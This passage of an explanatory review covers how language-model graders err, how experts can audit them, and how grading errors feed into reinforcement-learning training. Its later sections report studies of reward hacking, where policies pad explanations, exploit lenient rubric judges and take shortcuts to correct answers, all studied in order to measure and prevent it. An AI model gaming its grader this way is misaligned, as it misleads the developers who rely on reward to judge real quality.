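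Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of splitting a rubric into separate questions in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND. For each of 48 answers about biology, experts had listed 1 to 22 items that the answer should contain, and the grader either received the whole list at once or judged one item at a time. For 235 school essays, a language model turned the experts' rubric into a hierarchy of smaller criteria, and the researchers set the weights using artificial examples. The table gives the mean absolute error as a percentage of the scale.

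| Model | Biology, whole list | Biology, one item at a time | Essays, whole rubric | Essays, smaller criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% | 13.4% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% | 11.9% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% | 12.8% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% | 12.9% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% | 13.6% | 18.0% |

Judging one item at a time helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones. With 48 answers, only Claude 3.5 Haiku's improvement is large enough to be fairly convincing. The smaller criteria helped none of the models on the essays. The criteria and weights came from a model and artificial data, so this result is weak evidence against having an expert choose how to split a rubric.

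An automatic search for better prompts, which also relied on artificial examples, raised GPT-4.1's error from 10% to 47% on a test of whether chatbots had complied with harmful requests. Dev and colleagues recommend a single rubric as the default. They tested no reasoning models. Their result does not contradict the success of the prompt vote for proofs, because each call in that vote judged the whole proof instead of awarding points for part of it.

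### Judges with only four scores

Another way to simplify grading is to offer fewer scores. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave judges a reference solution and let them return only 0, 1, 6 or 7, with 6 as the pass mark. On 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, the open model GPT-OSS-120B made the same pass-or-fail decision as experts 87.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 did so 85.5% of the time, at about 100 times the cost. Failing every proof would have matched the experts 71.5% of the time.

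This scale works for pass-or-fail decisions because it leaves out partial credit. In ProofBench, 28% of the proofs have grades from 2 to 5, which the judge can't give. Grayzel did not run the same judges on the full scale, so we can't tell whether restricting the scale improved their pass-or-fail decisions.

Three inexpensive models then graded all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench. Requiring all three to pass a proof gave 310 passes, 45 of which the experts had failed. A majority vote passed 311 of the proofs that the experts had passed, up from 265, but also 107 that the experts had failed. Of the 45 proofs that all three models wrongly passed, 32 had an expert grade of 4 or 5. A judge that rates such a proof as mostly right has to choose between a 1 and a 6, and a 6 passes.

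Requiring all three models to agree passed 78% of the good proofs in IMO-GradingBench but only 59% of those in ProofBench. The most accurate of the three models on each benchmark was the least accurate on the other, so a published ranking of graders is a poor substitute for testing them on one's own material.

### Where mistakes cost the most

To decide which quality levels need the most attention, estimate the expected cost of errors at each one:

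$$\text{expected cost} = \text{share of work} \times \text{error rate} \times \text{cost per error}$$

For example, in Grayzel's results, the experts passed 341 of the 1,000 proofs. The benchmark has 300 proofs with a grade of 7, so the other 41 that passed had a 6. It has 162 with grades from 4 to 6, so 121 had a 4 or 5. In the table, a proof passes if all three models pass it, and a false rejection has a penalty of 1 unit.

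| Expert's grade | Share of work | Error rate | Cost per 1,000 proofs if a false acceptance costs 1 | Cost per 1,000 proofs if a false acceptance costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 53.8% | 2.4% | 13 | 65 |
| 4 or 5 | 12.1% | 26.4% | 32 | 160 |
| 6 or 7 | 34.1% | 22.3% | 76 | 76 |

The error rate is highest for proofs worth 4 or 5. But if false acceptances and false rejections are equally harmful, wrongly rejected good proofs do more than twice as much harm in total as wrongly accepted proofs worth 4 or 5, because there are more good proofs. Checking the proofs worth 4 or 5 first makes sense only if a false acceptance is at least 2.4 times as harmful as a false rejection. That could easily be true if the proofs will go into a textbook. In an exam, a student who fails unfairly may lose a place on a course but can appeal, while hardly anyone appeals against a mark that is too high.

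Partially correct answers can also account for fewer errors than the rest simply because there are fewer of them. If 5% of answers are partially correct and the grader misjudges 20% of those, it makes 10 errors per 1,000 answers. An error rate of only 3% on the other 95% adds 28 or 29. Some graders are worst at the ends of the scale. In Xiong and colleagues' essay study, the best essays lost the most points.

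This calculation shows where the losses are, but it isn't enough to decide what to check next, because the checker sees only the grader's decision. The value of checking one more decision depends on the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the loss that mistake would cause. In this example, 45 of the 310 passes were wrong (14.5%), as were 76 of the 690 fails (11.0%). If both kinds of mistake cause the same loss, an expert's time is better spent checking a pass, even though there are more mistakes among the fails.

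The chance that a grader's warning is real depends on how much of the work is faulty. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tests judges on clinical decisions with planted errors, such as wrong doses of medication. It estimates that 25% of the best judge's warnings would be real if 1% of decisions were faulty, and 63% would be real if 5% were faulty.

### Sending the middle scores to a person

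Gurin Schleifer and colleagues propose having people mark only the work that the grader gives a middle score. This works when the grader gives uncertain cases a middle score. Rechecking the 237 essays that Xiong and colleagues' model scored 2 out of 4 would have caught 71 of its 73 errors of two points or more. But it would have caught only 56% of all the model's errors, not much better than rechecking 237 essays chosen at random.

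The rule fails when the grader scores a nearly correct answer as perfect. It would not have sent a person any of the 98 "almost" proofs that ProofAutoGrader labelled correct. Work that gets a middling score may still need checking, but the rule directs the expert mainly to flaws the grader has already detected.

Looking for unusual combinations of results has a similar weakness. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) flags calculus solutions for review if repeated runs give very different scores, or if the final answer is right but the solution gets less than full credit. These checks can find good work that the grader marked too harshly, but they miss a solution with the right answer and faulty reasoning if it gets full marks every time.

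### Disagreement and low confidence

Some systems instead pass work to a person when the grader seems unsure, whatever score it gave. Deng and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 grade each short science answer ten times and accepted a label only if enough of the runs agreed.

| Labels | Answers graded automatically | Accuracy on those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two, loosest rule | 98.2% | 77.4% |
| Two, strictest rule | 85.6% | 81.1% |
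| Five, loosest rule | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| Five, strictest rule | 54.0% | 64.1% |

With two labels, the answers that only the loose rule accepted had the right label about 52% of the time, so the strict rule removed labels that were little better than chance. With five labels, the separation was much weaker, because the labels the strict rule removed were right 53% of the time and the ones it kept were right only 64% of the time. People would have to grade the 46% of the class's answers that the strict rule did not accept. Even if they graded those perfectly, 19% of the final labels would still be wrong, because all ten runs had agreed on the wrong label.

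Other systems have done much better. *CHiLLER* (Raikote, Miliou and colleagues, 2026) tested a grader with confidence scores adjusted to match its actual accuracy. The grader sent 29 of 180 student answers to teachers, and those 29 included 75% of the large grading errors, compared with about 16% expected from a random choice. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) describes the group's earlier system, which graded 35% to 65% of short answers by itself with a kappa of at least 0.80. That kappa may overstate how well the system grades if the answers it kept were mostly very good or very bad.

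The confidence level at which a grader should hand over to a person has to be set using graded examples. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier system that sets this threshold on a separate set of answers to limit errors among those it marks automatically. A raw confidence figure may not measure what the user thinks it does. In the clinical study, the prompt asked for the probability that an action was unsafe, but many judges returned high numbers for actions they had called safe.

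### Mistakes that graders share

Using several different models gives a better warning of grading errors than rerunning one, if the models make different mistakes. In Grayzel's results, 108 proofs passed by two votes to one, and experts had failed 62 of them (57%). Having an expert check those 108 would be well worth the time, but it would miss the 45 bad proofs that all three models passed, which made up 42% of the majority vote's false acceptances.

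The three models individually passed about 10%, 18% and 28% of the 659 proofs that the experts had failed. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have passed about 3 of the same proofs, but they passed 45. The models shared mistakes partly because some proofs are harder to judge than others, and partly because the scale pushed some 4s and 5s up to a 6.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared the most confident errors of two decision models with the verdicts of ordinary language models. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation, but the language models made most of the same errors. On essays, dialogues and chatbot answers, the median verdict of three language models from different companies repeated 73 of 84 of the most confident errors by Perplexity's Decider. A person who checked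 only the disagreements would therefore have seen 11 of those errors. For the other decision model, Jev, the median verdict repeated 82 of 84.

Many of these errors are debatable. Of the Decider's 72 errors on items that several people had rated, the raters had disagreed with one another on 67. A separate test on medical answers gives stronger evidence because the physicians had nearly always agreed. In that test, the three language models repeated Jev's most confident errors in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with about 10 expected if their mistakes were independent. They repeated the Decider's most confident errors in 16 of 36 verdicts, compared with an expected 9.

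Handing uncertain cases to a second model saved money but added little accuracy. When the second model was an inexpensive language model, the combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with the most favourable threshold.

Adding more judges has limited value for the same reason. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, a standard formula for the number of independent judges they are worth is

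$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge did better than the panel because the majority vote diluted its verdicts with redundant votes from weaker judges.

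### Random checks of accepted work

Only a check that ignores the grader's score, its confidence and its agreement with other graders can find the mistakes that all the graders miss. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the graders' accuracy and find the errors they share. Experts can create such a set by grading a random sample of accepted work.

Suppose an expert rechecks 60 of the 310 proofs that all three models passed and finds that 9 should have failed. The estimated share of bad proofs is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 26%, so between 25 and 81 of the 310 are probably bad. That may be enough to show that the grader is not ready to be used alone. If the expert finds no bad proofs among the 60, the true share could still be as high as about 5%.

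A small sample finds common problems quickly and can easily miss rare ones. If a share $q$ of the accepted work is bad, the chance of finding at least one bad piece in $n$ random checks is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

With 20 checks, the chance of finding at least one flaw is 96% if $q$ is 14.5%, but only 33% if $q$ is 2%. The expert needs about 150 checks for a 95% chance of finding a problem that affects 2% of the accepted work. This assumes that the expert recognises every flaw. An expert who overlooks a quarter of them needs about 200 checks.

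The checking budget should cover the random sample first, because the other checks can't show how many mistakes they miss. The rest can go to split votes, low-confidence verdicts and scores near the pass mark, ranked by the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do. When a random check finds a bad proof, other accepted solutions to the same problem are worth rechecking for the same flaw, because graders that missed it once will probably have missed it again.

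The person checking a mark also has to be more accurate than the automated grader. In the RAND study by Dev and colleagues, three administrative assistants graded some of the essays with a mean error of 15.9% of the scale, compared with 13.4% for GPT-4.1 with a single rubric. Three research assistants graded the biology answers with a mean error of 18.7%, compared with 12.0% for GPT-4.1. Only six people took part, and the biology difference was not statistically significant after allowing for differences between individual graders. Still, replacing an automated grader's mark with a non-expert's may well make it less accurate.

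## How grading errors enter the training signal

When a grader's marks are used as rewards to train a model, each wrong mark changes the model slightly, and the changed model writes the next batch of work. The effect of a grading error therefore depends on which answers it favours and how often the model comes to write them.

### From a grade to an update

A common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model under training is called the policy, and one round has four steps:

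1. **Sample.** The policy writes a group of answers to the same problem, for example eight.
2. **Grade.** The grader gives each answer a reward. A verifier gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. **Compare.** The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The difference is called the answer's advantage.
4. **Update.** A small change to the policy makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

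If three of the eight answers pass, the average reward is 0.375, so each pass has an advantage of +0.625 and each fail has −0.375. GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here 0.48, which turns these into +1.29 and −0.77. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that group.

Training subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, so a grader that scores every answer one point too high does no harm. Errors matter only when they favour some answers in the group over others.

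### What random errors do

Suppose the grader accepts wrong answers at a rate $a$ and rejects correct ones at a rate $b$, and a share $x$ of the answers are correct. A correct answer's expected reward is $1-b$ and a wrong answer's is $a$, so the group's average is $x(1-b) + (1-x)a$. Subtracting it gives the expected advantages:

$$A_{\text{correct}} = (1-x)(1-a-b), \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -x(1-a-b)$$

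A perfect grader would give advantages of $1-x$ and $-x$, so the errors shrink both by the same factor, $1-a-b$. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates for two graders on the same set of mathematics problems. A rule-based answer checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its factor is 0.90. A language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so its factor is 0.50.

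Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed how this factor affects a whole training run. If it is positive, the policy keeps improving and, given enough time, reaches the same result as it would with a perfect grader, though a factor of 0.5 means it needs roughly twice as many steps. At 0 the policy drifts, and below 0 it learns to give wrong answers. Their training runs with randomly flipped verdicts matched the predicted directions, but were too short to show where accuracy would have settled.

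At the same factor of 0.3, false acceptances slowed those runs more than false rejections did. Dividing by the standard deviation may be part of the reason. With groups of eight and a policy that is right 13% of the time, as it was at the start of those runs, the division leaves the expected gap between correct and wrong answers about a quarter larger when all the errors are false rejections than when they are all false acceptances.

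### One grader and three kinds of answer

The formula assumes that the grader accepts every wrong answer at the same rate, but a grader that misses subtle flaws accepts near misses more often than plainly wrong answers. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct answers, 60% of near misses and 5% of plainly wrong answers. The table shows the results for three groups of eight answers, with advantages given before division by the standard deviation.

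| Correct, near miss, plainly wrong | Grader's accuracy | False acceptance rate | Advantage, correct | Advantage, near miss | Advantage, plainly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 6 | 87.5% | 13% | +0.675 | +0.375 | −0.175 |
| 2, 4, 2 | 66% | 42% | +0.36 | +0.06 | −0.49 |
| 3, 5, 0 | 59% | 60% | +0.19 | −0.11 | – |

The grader is the same in every row. Its accuracy falls from 87.5% to 59% only because the groups contain more near misses.

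In the first group, the false acceptance rate of 13% and the false rejection rate of 10% give a factor of 0.77, which looks good. The formula then predicts an advantage of −0.10 for every wrong answer, including the near miss. But the near miss gets +0.375, so training makes it more likely. The false acceptance rate is low because it averages over all seven wrong answers, six of which are easy to reject.

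The difference in expected reward between a correct answer and a near miss is 0.3 in all three groups, against 0.85 between a correct answer and a plainly wrong one. The group's average cancels out of these differences, but it decides whether the near miss ends up above or below zero. If $c$ and $w$ are the shares of correct and plainly wrong answers, the near miss's advantage is

$$A_{\text{near miss}} = 0.55\,w - 0.3\,c$$

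where 0.55 is the near miss's lead over plainly wrong answers and 0.3 is its distance behind correct ones. Training therefore reinforces near misses until the group has about 1.8 correct answers for every plainly wrong one.

These figures are averages over many groups. In any one group, a near miss gets either 1 or 0. But over a long training run, accepting near misses 60% of the time has much the same effect as a rubric that gives them 60% of the marks. The grader's errors therefore add partial credit, even if the designer meant to reward only correct work.

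### The mix changes as the policy improves

Suppose the policy starts with 2% correct answers, 18% near misses and 80% plainly wrong answers. In a simple model like the earlier one for reward models, training multiplies each group's share by a factor proportional to $e^{ut}$, where $u$ is the group's expected reward and $t$ is the amount of training.

The table compares two graders with the same acceptance rates. The first passes each near miss with 60% probability. The second always passes the same 60% of near misses, because they contain a kind of flaw it never detects, and always fails the other 40%. Both randomly reject 10% of correct answers.

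| Training, $t$ | Correct, first grader | Near misses, first grader | Reward, first grader | Correct, second grader | Near misses, second grader | Reward, second grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 18% | 0.17 | 2% | 18% | 0.17 |
| 4 | 20% | 54% | 0.51 | 10% | 78% | 0.86 |
| 8 | 54% | 44% | 0.75 | 8% | 92% | 0.99 |
| 12 | 80% | 20% | 0.84 | 5% | 95% | 0.99 |

With the first grader, near misses triple before correct answers replace them. Meanwhile, the grader's accuracy drops from 85% to about 65% and later recovers. With the second grader, near misses come to outnumber correct answers permanently, because those with the unnoticed flaw always receive a reward of 1, while correct answers average 0.9. If the grader's false rejections also always fell on the same kind of correct answer, the policy would learn to avoid that kind, and the mix would settle at six near misses for every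 correct answer.

The two graders start with identical error rates for each kind of answer. Regrading the same near misses would distinguish the graders, since only the second would pass the same ones every time. Consistent errors are dangerous only if the policy can learn to reproduce what causes them, but near misses are easy to reproduce because an improving policy writes them anyway.

Answer checkers can also accept wrong answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four checkers on whole-number answers that were off by one. One checker accepted 16.0% of them overall, but it accepted none when the correct answer was below 10,000 and all of them when it was 10,000 or more, because it ignored differences of up to 0.01%.

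*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a grading error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on anything else about the question or answer. By that definition, both graders in the table make systematic errors, because both treat near misses differently from plainly wrong answers. The first grader's errors only delay learning in this model, so systematic errors don't always ruin a training run. But when Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted numerically close answers, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, and learning stalled.

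The model also keeps the acceptance rates fixed. They may get worse during training, since graders find a stronger author's errors harder to detect.

### What 58 studies found

In an October 2026 survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it.

- **Random errors** mostly slowed learning. In one study, a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards.
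- **Errors that the policy can learn to trigger** led to plateaus, where true performance stops improving while the reward keeps rising, or to collapse. This sometimes happened even when the error was rare at first. Some language-model judges accept certain responses with no real content, for example, and policies have discovered such responses during training.
- **Systematic errors that the policy cannot exploit** either had a limited effect or wore accuracy down gradually. Incomplete program tests raised the reward in one study without changing accuracy on new problems.

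Some apparent contradictions between studies arise because they tested different kinds of error. Studies that found training robust had mostly flipped verdicts at random, while one that described noisy data as destructive had used wrong reference answers drawn from the model's own mistakes. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is optimistic, as its title suggests, but it compares cheap language-model verifiers with stronger reference judges, so it cannot rule out biases that all the judges share.

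Grading errors that slow training can also leave the model permanently worse. Developers train for a limited time, so the model may not catch up before training ends. Many also add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Under that penalty, the point where the policy settles depends on the grader's errors, so longer training may not close the gap.

The evidence from these 58 studies is narrow. Of the 46 that trained a policy, 44 used a model from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. One Qwen model gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Researchers still disagree about why, but an improvement in such a model is weak evidence that its grader was accurate.

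There is a theory of how random errors affect GRPO-style training, but Gupta and Joshi found no equivalent for exploitable errors in their survey. A paper from the month before the survey partly fills that gap, for a simpler kind of training.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study a grader that accepts every correct answer and a fixed set of wrong ones, which they call accepted errors. Let $p$ be the share of all answers that the grader accepts, and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then $p(1-q)$.

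Training pushes $p$ up, because $p$ is the average reward. It puts no direct pressure on $q$ in either direction. If $p$ rises from 0.50 to 0.60 while $q$ rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the share of correct answers falls from 0.35 to 0.33. In general, reward rises while correctness falls when

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where the dots mean rates of change. The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards errors, and the right side is the correctness gained because the policy gets more answers accepted.

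Whether $q$ grows depends on two influences. First, common answers contribute more to each update, so accepted errors are reinforced more strongly the more of them there are. Second, the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones may also favour accepted errors over correct answers, or the reverse.

In the simplest case, the policy has a separate parameter for each of three answers: a correct one, an accepted error and a rejected one. Moya and colleagues' condition then reduces to $q > 1/2$, so accepted errors become more common relative to correct answers only if they already make up more than half of accepted answers. Real models share parameters between answers, and the threshold can be lower. In one of the paper's simulations, correctness fell throughout when $q$ started at 0.5. When it started at 0.3, correctness rose and then fell, and when it started at 0.1, correctness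 and reward both rose.

Near misses often resemble correct work so closely that the same changes to the policy make both more likely. Both influences are then weak, so $q$ should change slowly. This may be why, in a training run reported in *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the share of right answers reached through flawed reasoning stayed at around 30% while accuracy rose.

Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect accepted errors from the training record alone, even a complete one. The record contains the answers and the grader's verdicts, and it would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. Detecting them takes outside information, such as an expert's check of some accepted answers. In a small test on a language model, checking a quarter of the accepted answers and using the results to correct the updates led to 95.2% correct answers. Without the checks,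 the grader accepted 99.4% of answers and only 2.2% were correct.

### When a near miss is a useful step

If the task requires fully correct work, a near miss that the grader always passes is an accepted error in Moya and colleagues' sense. Rewarding it can still help early in training. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, about 92% of its groups of eight answers will contain no correct answer. A perfectly strict grader will fail every answer in those groups, so the policy will learn nothing from them. If near misses receive some reward, the policy can learn from those groups to write near misses instead of plainly wrong answers.

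Learning to write a flawed proof can lead to correct work, depending on the flaw. The earlier proof about primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 lacked one line of argument, so a policy that learns to write it only has to add that line. The similar argument for remainder 1 used a number that cannot work, so a policy that learns to write it has to abandon the construction before it can succeed.

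*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows how a policy can get stuck on middling answers. In the paper's basic model, each answer has its own parameter, and the gradient for that parameter is the answer's probability multiplied by its advantage. With the grader from the worked example, if the correct answer has a probability of 1%, one near miss has 30%, and many different wrong answers share the rest, then the correct answer's advantage is 0.68 and the near miss's is 0.38. But the near miss's gradient is about 17 times as large. The correct answer even becomes less likely at first, because the near miss gains probability faster.

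Rewarding middling answers can delay the policy in learning the correct one, and this delay provably has no upper limit as the correct answer's starting probability shrinks. Giving the middling answer a low reward avoids the delay, so a grader that is too harsh on near misses can sometimes speed up training. Middling answers need not slow the policy if they share features with correct ones, but if their features conflict, the policy may never reach the correct answer.

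Shang and colleagues also trained a model to follow two instructions at once. When it received half marks for following one, it sometimes learned to follow only the easier one. Half marks generally worked well when the model was about equally likely to follow either instruction at the start.

One response is to reward near misses early in training and penalise them later. Ding and colleagues do this for right answers with flawed reasoning, without a set schedule. They give a sound answer 1, a right answer with flawed reasoning 0 and a wrong answer −1. Before dividing by the standard deviation, the flawed answer's advantage is $w - c$, where $w$ and $c$ are the shares of wrong and sound answers. It is positive while wrong answers outnumber sound ones and becomes negative once the reverse is true. With an ordinary answer checker, flawed answers of this kind never get a negative advantage.

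This scheme works only for flaws that the grader notices. The level-by-level measurement is worth repeating on the policy's own work before using any grader for training. With 50 correct answers and 50 near misses, all checked by experts, the worked example's gap of 0.3 would have a 95% interval of about 0.14 to 0.46. That is enough to show that the grader can tell the two apart to some extent, but not to measure how well. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the error rates at both the start and the end of training, because a grader tested only on the starting model's answers may have seen very few near misses.

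## What happened when models were trained on imperfect grades

Reward can rise because the policy is doing better work or because it has learned what its grader gets wrong. Telling the two apart usually requires experts to mark the same answers. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided the need for experts by choosing a task in which a program can compute the correct mark for every answer, including its reasons.

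### Exact marks for stated reasons

The task is to explain the decisions of an access-control system, such as one that decides whether an AI agent may use a tool. Each request has ten features, including the tool, the user's role and the destination of the data, and an ordered list of rules allows or blocks it. Only 124,416 combinations of feature values are possible, so a program can check them all and find the smallest sets of features that determine each decision. The model being trained, which has about 4 billion parameters, has to state the decision and name the features that determine it.

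The exact reward is $2PR/(P+R)$, minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. Here $P$ is precision, the share of the named features that matter, and $R$ is recall, the share of the necessary features that the explanation names. The table covers the case where three features settle a decision and the policy states that decision correctly.

| Features named | Exact reward | Are the named features enough? | Recall only | Decision only |
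|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right three | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Two of the three | 0.80 | Below 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| The right three and five others | 0.55 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| All ten | 0.46 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

The last three columns are lenient rewards. Two of them penalise an explanation for leaving something out but not for adding irrelevant reasons. The researchers tested four other imperfect graders. One misread features at random, one confused similar features, one worked from a list with a rule missing, and one used a language model to pick out the named features.

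Every run lasted 150 steps and started from the same model, which had a true score of 0.731 on 96 test cases. A step gives no signal if all the answers in each group get the same reward. Where the table has two figures, they come from two runs.

| Training reward | Steps without a signal | Features named, start to end | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 11; 24 | 5.3 to 3.9; 4.0 to 3.8 | 0.838; 0.905 |
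| Are the named features enough? | 68; 51 | 6.0 to 7.5; 5.1 to 8.6 | 0.667; 0.639 |
| Recall only | 75 | 6.1 to 7.4 | 0.692 |
| Decision only | 137 | 6.2 to 4.6 | 0.714 |
| Misreads 5% of features | 0 | 4.7 to 3.8 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features | 0 | 5.8 to 4.3; 3.9 to 4.5 | 0.678; 0.648 |
| Language-model judge | 26 | 5.3 to 4.2 | 0.865 |
| One rule missing | 16; 4 | 5.0 to 3.3; 4.1 to 4.5 | 0.875; 0.840 |

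With the exact reward, the average true score rose to 0.871. When the reward depended only on whether the named features were enough, the policy learned to pad its explanations. In one run, the lenient score ended at 0.940 on the test cases while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The recall-only reward had the same effect.

Rewarding only the decision taught the policy almost nothing. It already got nearly every decision right, so in 137 of the 150 steps its answers all earned the same reward and gave no training signal. The true score ended at 0.714, within the margin of error of where it started.

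The grader that misread 15% of features did about as much damage as the lenient ones. That error rate is high, since with ten features it affects about 80% of explanations. But this grader's scores were low at the end (0.515 and 0.346), so a developer would have seen that something was wrong, whereas the lenient graders gave near-perfect scores. The grader with a missing rule also gave scores that were too low, by more than 0.3 at the end, but it still ranked most explanations in the right order, and the policy improved.

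Arunkumar and colleagues estimate that lenient graders did 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones for the same amount of misranking. They then repeated the experiment with different software, two models and various technical settings. In all ten new runs with the "enough features" reward, the policy ended with a lower true score than one trained on the exact reward, and in seven the difference was more than two standard errors. The difference was 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and none of the explanations they tested accounts for the drop. The ratio between lenient and strict graders was 3.2 in the new runs, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. There is fairly good evidence that lenient rewards cause padding on this task, but not of how much harm the padding does.

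The model also padded its explanations on real access rules that it had not seen in training. The padded explanations got the highest overall score of any version tested, 0.779, because naming nearly everything happened to raise the score on those rules. The problem showed up only in the separate precision figure.

### Credit for half a criterion

The rewards in that experiment were lenient by design, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found a similar problem with ordinary judges. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, with a rubric of yes/no criteria for each question. For each subject, they trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models then regraded the answers. The researchers counted a judge's credit for a criterion as wrong only if all three models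 rejected it.

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits, which a language model sorted by cause:

- **Part of the criterion was missing (36.0%).** One criterion requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood. An answer that mentions only the rise in plasma meets part of it.
- **The judge filled in something unstated (34.6%).** For example, the answer made a recommendation without the explanation that the criterion required.
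- **The match was too loose (29.4%).** The answer covered the right topic or a related idea, but not the specific claim.

In most of these cases, the judge gave full marks to work that only partly met a yes/no criterion, even though its prompt included the instruction to answer "no" if any part was missing. Both judges made the three kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes.

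The gap was smaller before training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for the stronger judge. The two counts use slightly different definitions of a wrong credit, but they suggest that training pushed the model towards answers that the weak judge misgrades.

Every 25 steps, the researchers checked the criteria the judge had newly credited. With the weak judge, the share credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. This share can rise because the policy exploits more mistakes or because it makes fewer real improvements. Both seem to have happened with the weak judge, since the reward from that judge kept rising after the other models' scores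 had levelled off.

HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, provides a separate check. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge scored 0.303 at step 200 and 0.316 at step 450. The weak judge was therefore nearly as useful as the stronger one for the first 200 steps, and most of the gap opened later. The weak judge's own reward did not indicate when to stop training.

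Using a stronger judge in medical training did not fix the problems with the rubric. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 during training. Three leading models rated the trained model's answers better on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but rated the untrained model's answers better on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points and factual correctness fell by 0.85. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, so longer answers could score higher even when they added errors.

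The regrading models agree with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but they may make some of the same mistakes as the judges. The researchers ran each configuration only once, though two larger policies trained with the weak judge showed the same rise in wrong credits.

### Right answers by shortcuts

Rewarding the final answer can also reward a lucky guess. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for shortcuts in eleven models' 3,528 solutions to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. The share of right-answer solutions that their panel of language models flagged ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. In one case, a model asked for the shape of a hanging elastic rope got stuck, recalled that the shape is a parabola, and added a two-line justification.

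Some of the flagged solutions are valid. One problem gives the product of six consecutive primes and asks for the primes. A model took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it replaces the number theory they expected. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so checking the product proves the answer is correct. Rewarding this solution is a mistake only if the designer wants a particular method.

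On solutions that experts had labelled, the panel caught 61% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Its misses outnumbered its false alarms, so the researchers call their percentages lower bounds. That may not hold for models that seldom take shortcuts. With these error rates, false alarms would outnumber misses whenever shortcuts made up less than about 30% of solutions. But the labelled set was chosen to include many suspicious solutions, so the false-alarm rate may usually be lower.

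The study trained no models. It conjectures that rewarding correct final answers encourages shortcuts, because a guess sometimes earns a reward and giving up never does. This is plausible, but the study's comparison of successive models doesn't settle it. The share of solutions with shortcuts fell from 49.5% to 37.0% over three GPT versions and from 20.7% to 13.4% over three Gemini versions. For Claude Opus it fell from 50.3% to 20.4%, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8. We can't tell whether training caused any of these changes without knowing which rewards the companies used.

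### When noisy grades were good enough

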